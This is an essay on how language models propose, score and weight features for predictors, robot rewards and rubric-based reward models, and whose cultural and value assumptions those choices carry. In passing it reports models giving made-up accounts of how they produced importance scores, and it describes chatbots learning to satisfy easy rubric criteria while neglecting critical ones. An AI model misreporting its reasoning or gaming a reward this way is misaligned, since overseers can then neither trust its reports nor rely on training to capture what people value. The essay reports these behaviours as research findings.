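# Whose Assumptions Language Models Bring When They Decide Which Features Matter

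## What it means for a language model to say which features matter

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text and follow instructions. Developers now ask these models which features of a situation matter for a task, such as which measurements help predict heart failure, which objects a robot arm carrying coffee should steer around, or which qualities a grader should look for in an answer. They use the replies to build predictors, robot objectives and the scoring systems that train other AI models. People often disagree about what matters, so a model's reply can fit some people's assumptions better than others'.

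Suppose a hospital asks a language model what makes a good letter advising a patient about treatment. The model's list includes "sets out the patient's options" but not "involves the family". Some readers find nothing missing, because they think a good letter lays out the choices and the patient decides whom to tell. Others think a family faces serious treatment together, so to them a letter written for the patient alone does only half of what it should. Neither group objects to anything on the list, so their disagreement about what it omits is easy to overlook.

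### Features, priors and rewards

A feature is a describable property of a case or response that a decision can depend on, such as distance to an obstacle or the clarity of an answer. A case or response can have a feature without being better for it. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between attributes and preferences. For example, every travel itinerary has a flight duration, but the preference for a short flight comes from the traveller. Similarly, Groups 1 and 2 could agree on exactly which letters involve the family and still disagree about whether involving the family makes a letter better.

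In statistics, a prior is a belief about an unknown quantity before the data come in. In *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026), each candidate feature has a prior probability of belonging in the statistical model, and a language model's judgments help to determine how those probabilities differ between features. A relevance prior is a judgment about which features matter for a task, and how much, made before anyone has looked at task data. In *LMPriors*, Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022) point out that a dataset may link the length of people's commutes to their favourite colour, but common sense still tells us to reject colour as a relevant feature. They also explain that ordinary learning algorithms ignore such knowledge because experts' priors are subjective and slow to collect for thousands of variables. A language model can provide these priors quickly, but they are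 still subjective.

A reward model is a function that scores behaviour or text, and developers use it to train an AI system or to select among its outputs. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) adds a relevance prior to such a model. A robot learns the weights from a person's demonstrations and then from the person's choices between pairs of motions. Before the person makes those choices, a language model reads the task description and estimates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant. For a feature judged irrelevant, the robot's starting belief about the weight is a bell curve centred on zero, and the curve is narrower when the estimated probability is higher.

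This is sensible for an apple lying on the table while the robot carries coffee. But suppose a letter-writing system worked the same way and the language model labelled f2 irrelevant. A reader from group 2 would have to make enough choices to move the weight on f2 away from zero. In the version where the robot also tells people which features to attend to, even that would not work, because the calculation treats their answers as carrying no information about features labelled irrelevant.

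Many reward models for text now use a rubric, a list of criteria against which a judge scores a response. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, require the criteria to be explicit, organised, separable from one another and independently checkable. A rubric is therefore a set of features in plain language. This is an advantage over a reward model that outputs a single number, because a reader from group 2 can read the list and see that f2 isn't on it.

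### Proposal, scoring and weighting

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, write the arithmetic of a rubric compactly. Each criterion $k$ has an importance weight $w_k$. A judge model answers yes or no to each criterion, giving $s_k = 1$ or $0$, and the response's score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

To use the formula, someone has to name the features (proposal), measure how far each one is present (scoring), and decide how much each counts (weighting). The following example shows how proposal and weighting affect three letters.

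| Letter | f1 only | f1 weight 3, f2 weight 1 | f1 weight 1, f2 weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out options, ignores family | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Involves family, omits options | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Does both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If both features are on the list, the letter that does both scores highest whatever the weights, and the groups can disagree about how to rank the other two letters. If f2 is an omitted feature (one that matters to some people but is absent from the set the reward can use), the letter that does both ties with the letter that ignores the family, so training on that score does not reward a system for mentioning relatives.

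Language models can leave out many of the criteria that people would include in a rubric. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the best of five rubric-writing methods recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria. They also compared model-written and human-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences, keeping the judge model fixed and changing only the source of the rubric. DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the response that humans preferred 57.8% of the time with its own rubric and 84.9% of the time with a human-written one. Across seven models, the gap ranged from 22 to 28 percentage points.

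In one of their examples, an omission reverses the verdict. The instruction asks for Java code that converts database queries from one system to another "to handle all the cases", which is impossible. The human rubric requires the response to admit this. The model's rubric leaves out that requirement and asks for particular software libraries instead, so the judge accepts code that only looks complete and rejects the response that admits the limit.

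That is strong evidence of omission, but only for criteria the annotators agreed on. Two annotators wrote each human rubric independently, and a senior reviewer then kept the criteria they shared and removed subjective ones. If one annotator had come from group 1 and the other from group 2, the reviewer would probably have removed f2, and the benchmark couldn't have shown that a model missed it.

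People can agree on which features matter and still score them differently. For example, they might disagree about whether a letter "involves the family" if its last line reads "feel free to bring a relative". Holter and colleagues call such descriptions soft, meaning that they permit several valid interpretations. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes on a shared rubric and then rated 360 AI-generated mental health responses on eight five-point scales. On the scale for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, Expert C gave high marks only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that A rated 4 on this scale, C rated 163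 a 2.

Three experts are enough to show that qualified people can apply different standards when using the same rubric, but too few to show how psychiatrists in general divide. Misreading the rubric is an unlikely explanation for the difference, since in the interviews both could say exactly what they were doing and why.

Better wording can settle some disagreements between annotators. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), some needed only a small edit such as "at least one section". Others, like whether the pattern on a guide cane was "too decorative", were harder to resolve, and the rubric's designers relied on what they remembered community members saying in workshops, which was not in the rubric's text. Agreement among judges can also mislead. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric made model judges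 agree more with each other without bringing them closer to humans.

Someone also has to decide how much each criterion counts. *Rubricon* (2026) uses HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which physicians wrote and weighted the criteria, although the readers are patients. HealthBench is the nearest real counterpart to the patient letter. Fu and colleagues instead have a language model assign a weight from 1 ("non-critical polish") to 3 ("core need") as it writes each criterion.

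Model judges also don't always follow human priorities. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the human rubric made naming a real NFL quarterback mandatory. The judge noted that both responses failed this requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five items, treating the mandatory item as one among several.

### Relevance for prediction and relevance for reward

Researchers can sometimes test whether a model picked the right features. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) asked models to rate, from 0 to 1, how important a feature such as blood pressure is for predicting an outcome such as heart failure. The models saw the features' names but no training data. The researchers then trained ordinary predictors on the top-rated features and measured how well they performed on real cases. GPT-4's selections gave results competitive with those of LASSO, a standard statistical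 method that selects features from the data.

*When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (Memar, Wang and Agah, 2026) reports a result less favorable to language models. On three held-out classification tasks, LASSO averaged 0.910 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.878, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.819. Both are far weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the result doesn't establish what language models can do. It does show how to settle a dispute over a model's choice of features. Anyone who doubts the choice can train the predictor and check the score, which doesn't depend on whether they belong to group 1 or group 2.

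The letter has no set of right answers to check against. A hospital could send letters with and without f2 and count how many patients keep their appointments, to find out whether involving the family predicts attendance. But someone would still have to decide that the purpose of a good letter is attendance. A reader who cares most about whether the patient understood the choice would measure something else. When relevance concerns a reward, the standard is what people value, so setting it includes choosing whose values count.

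*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a training rubric for an ethical dilemma in which a mother needs bone marrow and her child doesn't want to be the donor. One item, marked essential, requires the answer to state clearly that nobody should overrule the child. Many readers would defend that item, but someone who sees the decision as the family's might write a different one, and they could not settle the disagreement by checking a record of outcomes.

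Robotics researchers face the same choice, usually with less at stake. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 decide which objects and colours a robot needs to consider for a task, such as fetching something to drink water from. Three of the authors defined the "true" answers for the tests, and the team compared GPT-4's choices with those of 18 people recruited from the MIT community. Who makes these choices hardly matters for drinking vessels, but for the letter, three authors from group 1 would produce a standard under which leaving out f2 is correct.

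In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find features missing from a robot's reward. They acknowledge that the method works only where the model's prior agrees with the desired behaviour. With a letter, one has to ask whose desires those are.

### Three readings of "whose"

"Whose assumptions does the model bring?" can be a question about whose judgments the model's judgments resemble, whose text or ratings caused the model to judge as it does, or whose interests its judgments serve. People confuse these questions.

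For the letter, the model's list resembles group 1's, but this doesn't show that group 1 wrote the text the model learned from. Both groups may have written at length about families, and a company may then have told its raters to favour short letters, which led the model to drop features such as f2.

People's ratings can also shape a model's judgments without those judgments resembling any one person's. On the boundaries scale in Jafari and colleagues' study, Expert A's ratings averaged 3.8 and Expert C's averaged 2.1. Averaging the two gives about 3.0, a standard that neither psychiatrist holds. A reward model fitted to such averages would learn from both psychiatrists but wouldn't reproduce either one's judgments.

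A person's interests can differ from both, so a model can share someone's view of a good letter and still serve that person badly. A patient in group 1 who goes home alone after an operation might have done better with a letter that involved a relative. A patient in group 2 might welcome a plain list of options that nobody at home had mentioned.

Each reading needs its own evidence. Testing for resemblance means comparing the model's judgments with those of a chosen group of people, the reference group. To establish a cause, someone has to change the text or the ratings, train the model again and see whether f2 turns up. The common claim that text corpora contain "human priors" is about causes, and it doesn't specify which humans. To judge whose interests are served, a researcher has to track what happens to the people who receive the letters and have some view of what would be good for them.

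### Direct and indirect evidence

Even for resemblance alone, some evidence bears on features more directly than other evidence. Direct evidence concerns which features a model picks and how heavily it weights them. A researcher can ask the model to list the features and say how much each one matters, which gives each feature's stated importance. The researcher can also show the model pairs of letters and use regression to estimate how much f2 affects its choices, which gives f2's revealed weight.

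Some of the best-known work on whose views models reflect measured opinions rather than judgments about which features matter. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) gave models multiple-choice survey questions and compared the distribution of their answers with the distribution of people's answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) did the same with the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and tested whether prompting a model in another language moves its answers towards those of that language's speakers.

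Suppose such a survey asked whether relatives should have a say in medical decisions. A model could answer as group 2 does and still leave f2 off its list for the letter. The survey question already mentions the family, so it doesn't test proposal, the step at which the model left out f2. It also tests little of weighting, because a model can agree that relatives should have a say without giving up anything else, whereas including f2 in a one-page letter leaves less room for f1 and everything else. Conversely, a model might side with group 1 on the survey and yet include f2, because the hospital letters in its training text routinely mention next of kin.

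Opinion surveys are therefore indirect evidence about feature relevance. But they have large samples and record each person's age, country and religion, whereas the feature studies above had only three psychiatrists or 18 people from around MIT. If a model's survey answers differ greatly from group 2's, that is a good reason to check what the model puts in the letter.

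## How relevance judgments are obtained from a model

Someone has to write a question and decide how to use the reply to find out what a language model treats as relevant. In most of the methods below, people also write the list of candidate features, and the model can only keep or drop what is on it. If a hospital used such a method and nobody had put "involves the family" on its list for the patient letter, the model couldn't add it.

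### Yes or no for each feature

Choi and colleagues asked GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, about one feature at a time. Their breast cancer prompt opens with a sentence about a medical institute that wants to use images of cell nuclei to predict which patients have cancer. Four worked examples follow, each with a feature's name, a short description, the answer Y or N, and a reason. The prompt ends with the feature in question and a blank for the answer.

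GPT-3 doesn't have to write anything out. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the researchers read off the probabilities of Y and N after the prompt $c$ and calculate

$$\text{score}(c) = \log p(\text{Y} \mid c) - \log p(\text{N} \mid c)$$

If Y has a probability of 0.6 and N has 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If they are equally likely, the score is zero. The researchers keep each feature whose score exceeds a threshold they choose.

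The researchers also wrote the worked examples, one of which marks a patient's birthplace N because "the birthplace cannot cause someone to get breast cancer". But the task is prediction, and a feature can help predict an outcome without causing it. Breast cancer is more common in some countries than in others, so someone planning a screening programme might well have answered Y. The prompt therefore contained the researchers' own prior about relevance before GPT-3 judged any features.

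The method was tested by mixing columns from an unrelated dataset into the target dataset and checking whether GPT-3 removed them. Adding 30 breast cancer measurements to a dataset for predicting income lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 85.1%, and GPT-3's selection brought it back to 89.5%. Across four such mixtures, the selection recovered all of the lost accuracy twice and part of it twice. In another test, GPT-3 kept gender and age from the income data as predictors of breast cancer. These were counted as irrelevant columns, though most doctors would want to know both.

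Choi and colleagues also used GPT-3's judgments to modify the reward for a simulated robot that had to cross an island without entering the water. The original reward had no penalty for getting wet. The prompt stated that the robot was not waterproof, and GPT-3 judged whether being in the water, close to it or further away was good, neutral or bad. They converted the probabilities of those answers into a bonus, which ranged from −1 in the water to 0.95 at the greatest distance. During training the robot entered the water about 2,900 times, compared with 8,300 times without the bonus. People had chosen the feature and explained why it mattered, so GPT-3's judgments determined only the value of the bonus at each distance.

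A language model's probabilities can also be used to score how plausible a whole configuration is, such as a set of labels for all the objects in a picture. *LaMPP* (2023) describes a method that computes this score and combines it with the evidence from the image.

### Scores, rankings and dialogue

Companies often don't give users access to a model's probabilities, so Jeong and colleagues worked from the text of the replies. They asked in three ways:

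- **Score.** This is the rating from 0 to 1 described earlier. The model sees one feature at a time and gives its reasoning. For "number of times pregnant" as a predictor of diabetes, GPT-4 returned 0.7 and mentioned gestational diabetes.
- **Ranking.** The prompt contains all the features, and the model puts them in order.
- **Dialogue.** The model picks one feature. The researchers train a predictor on it, add the predictor's performance to the prompt and ask for the next feature. Some information from the data therefore reaches the model, unlike in the other two forms.

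With GPT-4, the three forms led to similar results on almost every dataset. With the smaller Llama-2 models, the choice of form mattered more.

Jeong and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with the LASSO, the statistical method from the previous section, on 14 small datasets. They trained predictors on growing shares of the features and summarised performance over the whole range. By that measure, the LASSO did better than GPT-4 on 11 of the 14 datasets, though some of the gaps were tiny (0.783 against 0.781 on a diabetes dataset). GPT-4 beat random selection on all 14. It did better on larger datasets with about 3,000 columns, where its scores gave the best overall results on US census tasks and roughly matched HSIC-Lasso, another statistical method, on hospital records.

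It's hard to say what a score of 0.7 means when a model gives it to a feature. When the researchers asked GPT-4 what its score captured, its answer referred to statistical analysis, but it retracted this claim after they pointed out that it had no data. Llama-2's explanation was that it had used Shapley values, a way of dividing the credit for a prediction among features, but it couldn't have computed them. GPT-3.5 added 0.2 to 0.5 and then made up a normalisation step to explain why its answer was 0.6. Asking for scores from 0 to 10, or from 8 to 24, also changed the order of the features, though less so for larger models. The scores are best read as a rough ordering, and a feature's stated importance may differ from the weight it gets in the model's choices.

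Bal-Ghaoui and Sabri (2025), in *LLM-FS-Agent*, replaced the single question with a debate. One role proposes a score for a feature, a second refines it using statistics, a third argues against it, and a fourth weighs the arguments and sets the final score. Compared with asking for a score directly, the debate raised accuracy for three of the five small models they tried and lowered it for two. Because the same model plays all four roles, the debate may catch careless reasoning, but it doesn't add a view of what matters from outside that model.

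### Deciding what a robot sees

In the work on language-guided abstraction, Peng and colleagues used GPT-4's judgments to decide which parts of a scene would reach a robot at all. The method has four steps:

1. Software turns the scene into text, as a list of objects and their colours.
2. GPT-4 receives a command, such as "Bring me something to drink water out of", and a candidate object or colour. It reasons step by step about whether the target could have that property and finishes with yes or no. With 29 object types and 81 colours and textures, a full pass takes 110 questions.
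3. An image editor masks the scene, setting the pixels of relevant objects to one and everything else to zero.
4. The robot learns to act from a few dozen demonstrations, using the masked images.

In the main version, the robot receives neither the command nor the original picture, so if GPT-4 wrongly drops an object, no number of demonstrations can restore it. This is stricter than the setup for the coffee-carrying robot in the previous section, where a person's choices could still overrule the model. Peng and colleagues also tried a more cautious variant that gives the robot both the mask and the original picture.

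The team compared GPT-4's selections with those the 18 participants from around MIT typed in for 13 simulated tasks. Robots trained with either set did better than robots trained on unmasked images at every number of demonstrations from 10 to 50, and GPT-4's selections worked about as well as the human ones. Participants also spent significantly less time when they corrected GPT-4's selections instead of typing their own, though people who start from a filled-in list may accept items they wouldn't have thought of.

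On a real robot, most failures came from the first step, when the captioning software detected an object but couldn't describe it. GPT-4 can only judge objects that have been described in text.

### Later comparisons

Those experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-4 and are now mainly of historical interest. Later work has tried to determine what the models' selections depend on.

Li, Tan and Liu (2024) compared two kinds of prompt in *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection*. One describes the dataset and the feature in words, and the other lists values of the feature alongside values of the outcome. Descriptions worked better for almost every model and task. With the value-based prompts, increasing the number of examples from 64 to 128 made feature selection for classification worse in all four models tested. On the full datasets, GPT-4 with descriptions averaged 0.783 on classification,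 where guessing would score 0.5. The best of three statistical methods averaged 0.798, and the other two scored slightly lower than GPT-4. These models seem to judge relevance mostly from their associations with the words and to learn little from the numbers.

Feature names help only if the model recognises them. Li and colleagues found that models had trouble with the gene identifiers in a lung cancer dataset, so the researchers looked up each gene in a public database and added its description to the prompt. The features selected this way predicted survival only slightly better than randomly selected ones (0.657 against 0.652 on a measure of how well predictions rank patients).

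More recently, Memar and colleagues systematically studied when language models help with feature selection. They gave the models the features' names along with summary statistics such as averages and ranges. The table gives averages over three classification and three regression datasets. The regression measure is R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Method | Features kept | Classification | Regression |
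|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| LASSO | 67% | 0.910 | 0.620 |
| mRMR (statistical) | 49% | 0.889 | 0.692 |
| Boruta (statistical) | 38% | 0.899 | 0.662 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 |

Llama beat the LASSO on regression, mainly because the LASSO did badly on one Parkinson's disease dataset. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models because the statistical methods had access to every row, including the test rows. Memar and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the statistical methods used only training rows and kept about a third of the features. The LASSO then scored 0.877 on classification, almost the same as Llama with nearly twice the share of features. The researchers also trained Qwen with reinforcement learning to choose better features. One version improved on regression but got worse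 on classification, and the other showed no consistent gain.

To test how much Qwen relied on column names, they gave it the same datasets with the real names, with meaningless names, and with the real names attached to the wrong columns, keeping the number of selected features constant. On the regression tasks, average R² was 0.556 with real names and 0.359 with meaningless ones. On a house-price dataset, putting the names on the wrong columns cut R² from 0.886 to 0.542. The selections made with right and wrong names shared about a third of their names and none of their columns, so Qwen was following the labels even though the summary statistics no longer matched them. Jeong and colleagues had found a similar dependence in GPT-4. When they replaced the column names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, its selections did worse than random ones on 11 of 14 datasets.

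### Why predictive success doesn't show neutrality

A model can have a slant even if its selections predict well, because researchers measure accuracy against a dataset, and people decided what to record in it, what to call the columns and which outcome to predict.

Suppose the hospital has a table of past letters, with columns for length, reading level and whether the letter set out the options, but no column for whether it involved the family. Even if a model always picked the best predictors in that table, we couldn't learn from its accuracy whether involving the family matters.

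The outcome may itself be somebody's judgment. One of Jeong and colleagues' datasets has chemical measurements of Portuguese wines, and the task is to predict whether a wine is of high or low quality. Another has criminal defendants' records, and the task is to predict whether a defendant "carries high risk of recidivism". A model that predicts these outcomes well has picked features that fit the standards of the people or programs that graded the wines or assessed the defendants.

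Feature names also bring in conventions. The US census data include an income-to-poverty ratio, which compares a household's income with an official threshold for its size. A model trained on a lot of text about US statistics will have learned what this column is for and may rank it highly, which would be correct for the census data. That success would show that the model has learned the convention behind the column, not that its judgments are free of conventions.

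Quite different selections of features can also predict almost equally well. In the table above, Boruta kept 38% of the features and scored 0.899 on classification, while the LASSO kept 67% and scored 0.910. Accuracy gives little reason to choose between such selections, although the people described in the data might care which one a bank or a court uses. An average can also hide poor results for a smaller group. Choi and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues both warn about this, and Jeong and colleagues add that it isn't obvious how to build a fairness requirement into a method that works only by prompting.

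Conventions hardly matter for many features. The size of a tumour, for example, predicts cancer whatever anyone thinks about it. The accuracy results are good evidence that language models contain useful information about medicine, housing and income. But these results support a model's choices only where people already agree on the columns and the outcome, and the readers of the patient letter do not agree on them.

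The same difficulty is easier to see in the robot study, because three of its authors chose the "true" features. For "a consonant with a warm color", they listed the letters G, M, R and V. They left out T, which was also in the robot's world and fit the description. GPT-4 included T, but the researchers drew the test scenes from their own list, so T was never tested and GPT-4 got no credit for including it.

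It's less clear who was right about the colours. The researchers counted wood, brick and tiger stripes as warm, and GPT-4 didn't. GPT-4 also accepted stripes of dark red and green but rejected stripes of red and green, an inconsistency that can easily happen when each colour is a separate question. Some of these differences are mistakes by either the researchers or GPT-4. But whether wood is a warm colour is a matter of convention, and the test treats the researchers' convention as the truth.

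### What the prompt leaves unsaid

A prompt rarely specifies where the task takes place, who is asking or what the answer is for, so the model has to rely on an assumption about each.

Two of Jeong and colleagues' datasets concern car prices. The prompt for one refers to the price of a car in Australia. The prompt for the other refers only to "a used car", and even the longer version with background information gives no country. That version can include a worked example, which scores the difference between dealers and private sellers at 0.2 on the grounds that dealers have overheads and can offer warranties, but age and mileage generally matter more. This may well be true of the market the writer had in mind, but the prompt doesn't identify that market.

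A model's cultural assumptions can go unnoticed when the list of candidates leaves little to disagree about. Peng and colleagues asked for "something from a typical kitchen" without naming a country, and the correct answer was a bowl, a pan or a container. Most of the other objects on their list of 29 were letters and geometric shapes. If the list had included a wok, a tortilla press and a samovar, the answer would have depended on whose kitchen it was, and a model that defaults to US norms would have answered for a US kitchen without indicating that it had. Peng and colleagues recommend letting a person edit GPT-4's selections when the stakes are high or individual preferences matter. This helps the person editing, provided they notice what is missing.

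A missing purpose can matter just as much. In their experiment with names, Memar and colleagues hid the names of the dataset and the outcome, so Qwen had to choose predictors without being told what they should predict. Real column names still improved its selections considerably. Presumably the columns together suggested what the table was about, and Qwen chose features that suited a plausible goal. This is useful when the guess is right. But if a hospital asks which features of a letter matter without saying what the letter should achieve, the model may assume the goal is attendance, legal protection or the patient's peace of mind, and its list may not show which.

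People also supply purposes that the prompt doesn't state. In one of Jeong and colleagues' optional worked examples for the data on criminal defendants, year of birth scores only 0.1 because it supposedly isn't directly relevant to reoffending and "may introduce unwanted biases". The first reason is doubtful, because younger people reoffend more often. The second is about fairness, although the score is only meant to measure how important the feature is for prediction. The researchers had tried to choose examples whose relevance was unambiguous, but this one still includes a value judgment.

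Adding background information to the prompt is an obvious remedy. When Jeong and colleagues added a description of each dataset, GPT-4's selections generally improved a little, while some of the other models did worse. But the descriptions covered things like how the data were collected, and the selected features were still judged by how well they predicted. For the patient letter, the model needs to know what readers want from it. None of these experiments changed only the country or the person asking. A hospital could easily do that by asking for the features of a good letter, first without naming a country and then naming several different ones, and checking which of the later lists the first one resembles.

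## How proposed features become a reward

A list of features has no effect on an AI system until someone turns it into a score, with a weight for each feature. In robotics, researchers usually fit the weights to a person's behaviour. For text, developers often have a language model write both the list and the weights. Either way, the score depends only on the listed features, and leaving one out can also distort the weights of the others.

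### Finding a robot's missing features

In a linear reward, each feature $\phi_i$ has a weight $\theta_i$, and the reward for a robot's path $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = \theta \cdot \phi(\tau) = \theta_1\phi_1(\tau) + \theta_2\phi_2(\tau) + \dots$$

One feature might be the distance between a coffee cup and a laptop, added up over the robot's path. The robot keeps the cup away from the laptop if this feature has a positive weight, and takes whatever path is convenient if the weight is zero.

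People can rarely state their weights as numbers, so researchers infer them from demonstrations. They call this inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour, while the inverse starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The maximum-entropy version assumes that people tend to choose good paths but sometimes make mistakes:

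$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}}$$

The sum runs over all the paths the person could have taken. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the demonstrations are as probable as possible. If the person stays further from the laptop than the current weights predict, the algorithm raises the weight on distance. It can't learn a weight for a feature that isn't in $\phi$.

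In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng and colleagues have a language model fill such gaps. Their method, ALGAE, is a loop:

1. The robot works out the best path under its current features and weights.
2. GPT-4o receives this path, labelled as incorrect, together with the person's demonstration, a description of the task and the names of the features already in use. It names one new feature that would explain the difference.
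3. GPT-4o writes code that calculates the new feature from the robot's position data.
4. The algorithm adds the feature and refits the weights by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.
5. If the robot's new best path is still too far from the demonstration, the loop starts again.

The researchers tested a simulated robot arm carrying coffee, each time leaving one preference out of its reward. The table shows results after they moved the goal to a new place. A score of 1 means the path was the best possible under the person's true reward, and 0 means it was the worst possible.

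| Method | Distance from laptop | Height above table | Cup upright | Distance from person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Model lists all features at once | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Model lists features and sets weights | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| No features, only raw position data | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Random path | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

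When GPT-4o listed all the features at once, its rewards tended to include many irrelevant ones, and the algorithm couldn't determine which to ignore from only a few demonstrations. ALGAE avoids this by prompting for one feature at a time, and only when the robot's behaviour is still wrong. Its advantage was large for the laptop but absent for distance from the person, where letting the model set the weights too worked just as well.

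A demonstration narrows down the missing feature, but rarely to a single candidate. A path that bends around a laptop also bends away from whatever else is on that side of the table. GPT-4o has to choose between these explanations using its assumptions about what people usually care about. The prompts encourage this by telling it to pick the most likely explanation and, for one robot, to make sure the feature is "semantically sensible for the goal". Someone with an unusual reason for the detour would therefore have a more common reason built into their robot. This is why Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE works only where the model's prior agrees with the desired behaviour.

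Their experiments don't test that limit much, because few people would object to keeping coffee away from a laptop. The prompt for the robot arm also made the guess easier by naming only two objects near the arm, a person and the laptop, and describing the cup as fragile and at risk of slipping.

The stopping test in step 5 also helped. It compared the two paths on the true features, which the researchers knew and the robot didn't. Outside an experiment nobody has a list of the true features, and Peng and colleagues suggest a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead. For the patient letter, the result would then depend on whether that person came from group 1 or group 2.

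### Corrections and questions

A feature list can also be too long or too specific. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a successor to ALGAE that starts from a correction in ordinary words, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then makes up to three kinds of edit. It can add a feature (distance from the laptop), broaden one (distance from any electronic device) or remove one that no longer seems relevant (distance from a wooden bowl).

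On seven navigation tests in a small grid world, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 and ALGAE between 0.59 and 1.00, using the same kind of scale as before. ALGAE matched FLEX only when a new feature was all the robot needed.

With FLEX, a person can supply a feature that the model would never have proposed, but the model still interprets what the person says. If a patient from group 2 complained that the letter ignored her daughter, the model would decide whether the existing features already cover the complaint, how far to broaden it, and which other features to drop. It might add "involves the family", or it might treat the complaint as covered by "has a considerate tone" and add nothing. The paper acknowledges that FLEX's reliance on common sense works for widely held preferences but "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones".

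In a user study, the researchers told 12 people from a university pool which preference to convey, so the study didn't test this limit. The participants rated FLEX as better than ALGAE at understanding their intent. This is good evidence that people can convey an assigned preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, but little evidence about whether they can convey one that is unusual for the model.

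A robot can also ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who shows a robot several times how to carry a cup. The cup's angle hardly varies between demonstrations, but its distance from the laptop varies a lot. Either the person doesn't care about the laptop, or they were too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it. To express this, the researchers give each feature an attention level $\beta_i$ as well as a weight:

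$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

When $\beta_i$ is close to zero, every value of $\theta_i$ fits the demonstrations equally well. The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been attending to them. It then tells the person it's uncertain about, for example, distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account.

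This can correct a weight that the first demonstrations left unclear, but only for a feature the robot already has. Here too, a language model supplies a prior over the features, so the robot probably won't ask about any that the model rates as irrelevant. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues also assume that the robot starts with a list of candidate features, which may come from a language model.

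In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) give the language model examples of expert and random behaviour, but no description of the task, and have it write several complete reward functions as Python programs. The system keeps the programs that best distinguish the expert's states from the others and gives the model the cases they got wrong so that it can revise the programs. A simulated four-legged robot trained on the resulting reward scored about 6,100, close to the 6,200 it reached when trained on the task's true reward.

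In this method, a feature missing from the first draft can be added later if leaving it out causes visible errors, which depends on the examples. If experts from group 1 had written all the model letters, a program could still separate them from random text without checking for the family.

### Rubrics as rewards

Demonstrations suit a task such as carrying a cup, but no one can demonstrate a good answer to every request to a chatbot. Developers can instead train the chatbot with a rubric for each request. The chatbot writes several responses, a judge model checks each one against the rubric's criteria, and the training algorithm makes responses with higher scores more likely. The score is again a linear reward, with the judge's yes-or-no answers as the features and the importance of each criterion as the weights.

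*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a language model to write both. The model receives the question and a reference answer, and assigns each criterion a weight and one of four categories:

- **Essential** criteria are critical facts or safety checks, and a response that misses one is invalid.
- **Important** criteria concern key reasoning or completeness.
- **Optional** criteria concern style or extra depth.
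- **Pitfall** criteria describe common mistakes and omissions.

This prompt already contains a judgment about what matters. It makes conciseness optional, for instance, though a frightened patient may need a short letter more than a complete one. The model also has to decide whether "involves the family" is a safety check, a matter of completeness or a nice extra.

A good list of criteria can still be weighted badly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that criteria in a weighted sum can compensate for one another. Suppose a rubric has one critical criterion with a weight of 3 and three minor ones with a weight of 1 each. A response that meets only the minor criteria scores 0.5, the same as a response that meets only the critical one. The chatbot can then learn to meet the easy criteria and neglect the critical one. But anyone who reads the rubric can see this problem, and developers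 can fix it by raising the critical criterion's weight or by giving credit only when every criterion in a group is met.

Another option is to show the judge the whole checklist and ask for a single score. The judge could then consider a feature that isn't on the list, such as whether the letter mentions relatives. This might make up for an omission from the list, but it would also bring in the judge's own assumptions, and nobody could tell from the score which features the judge had counted.

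### What RubricBench measures

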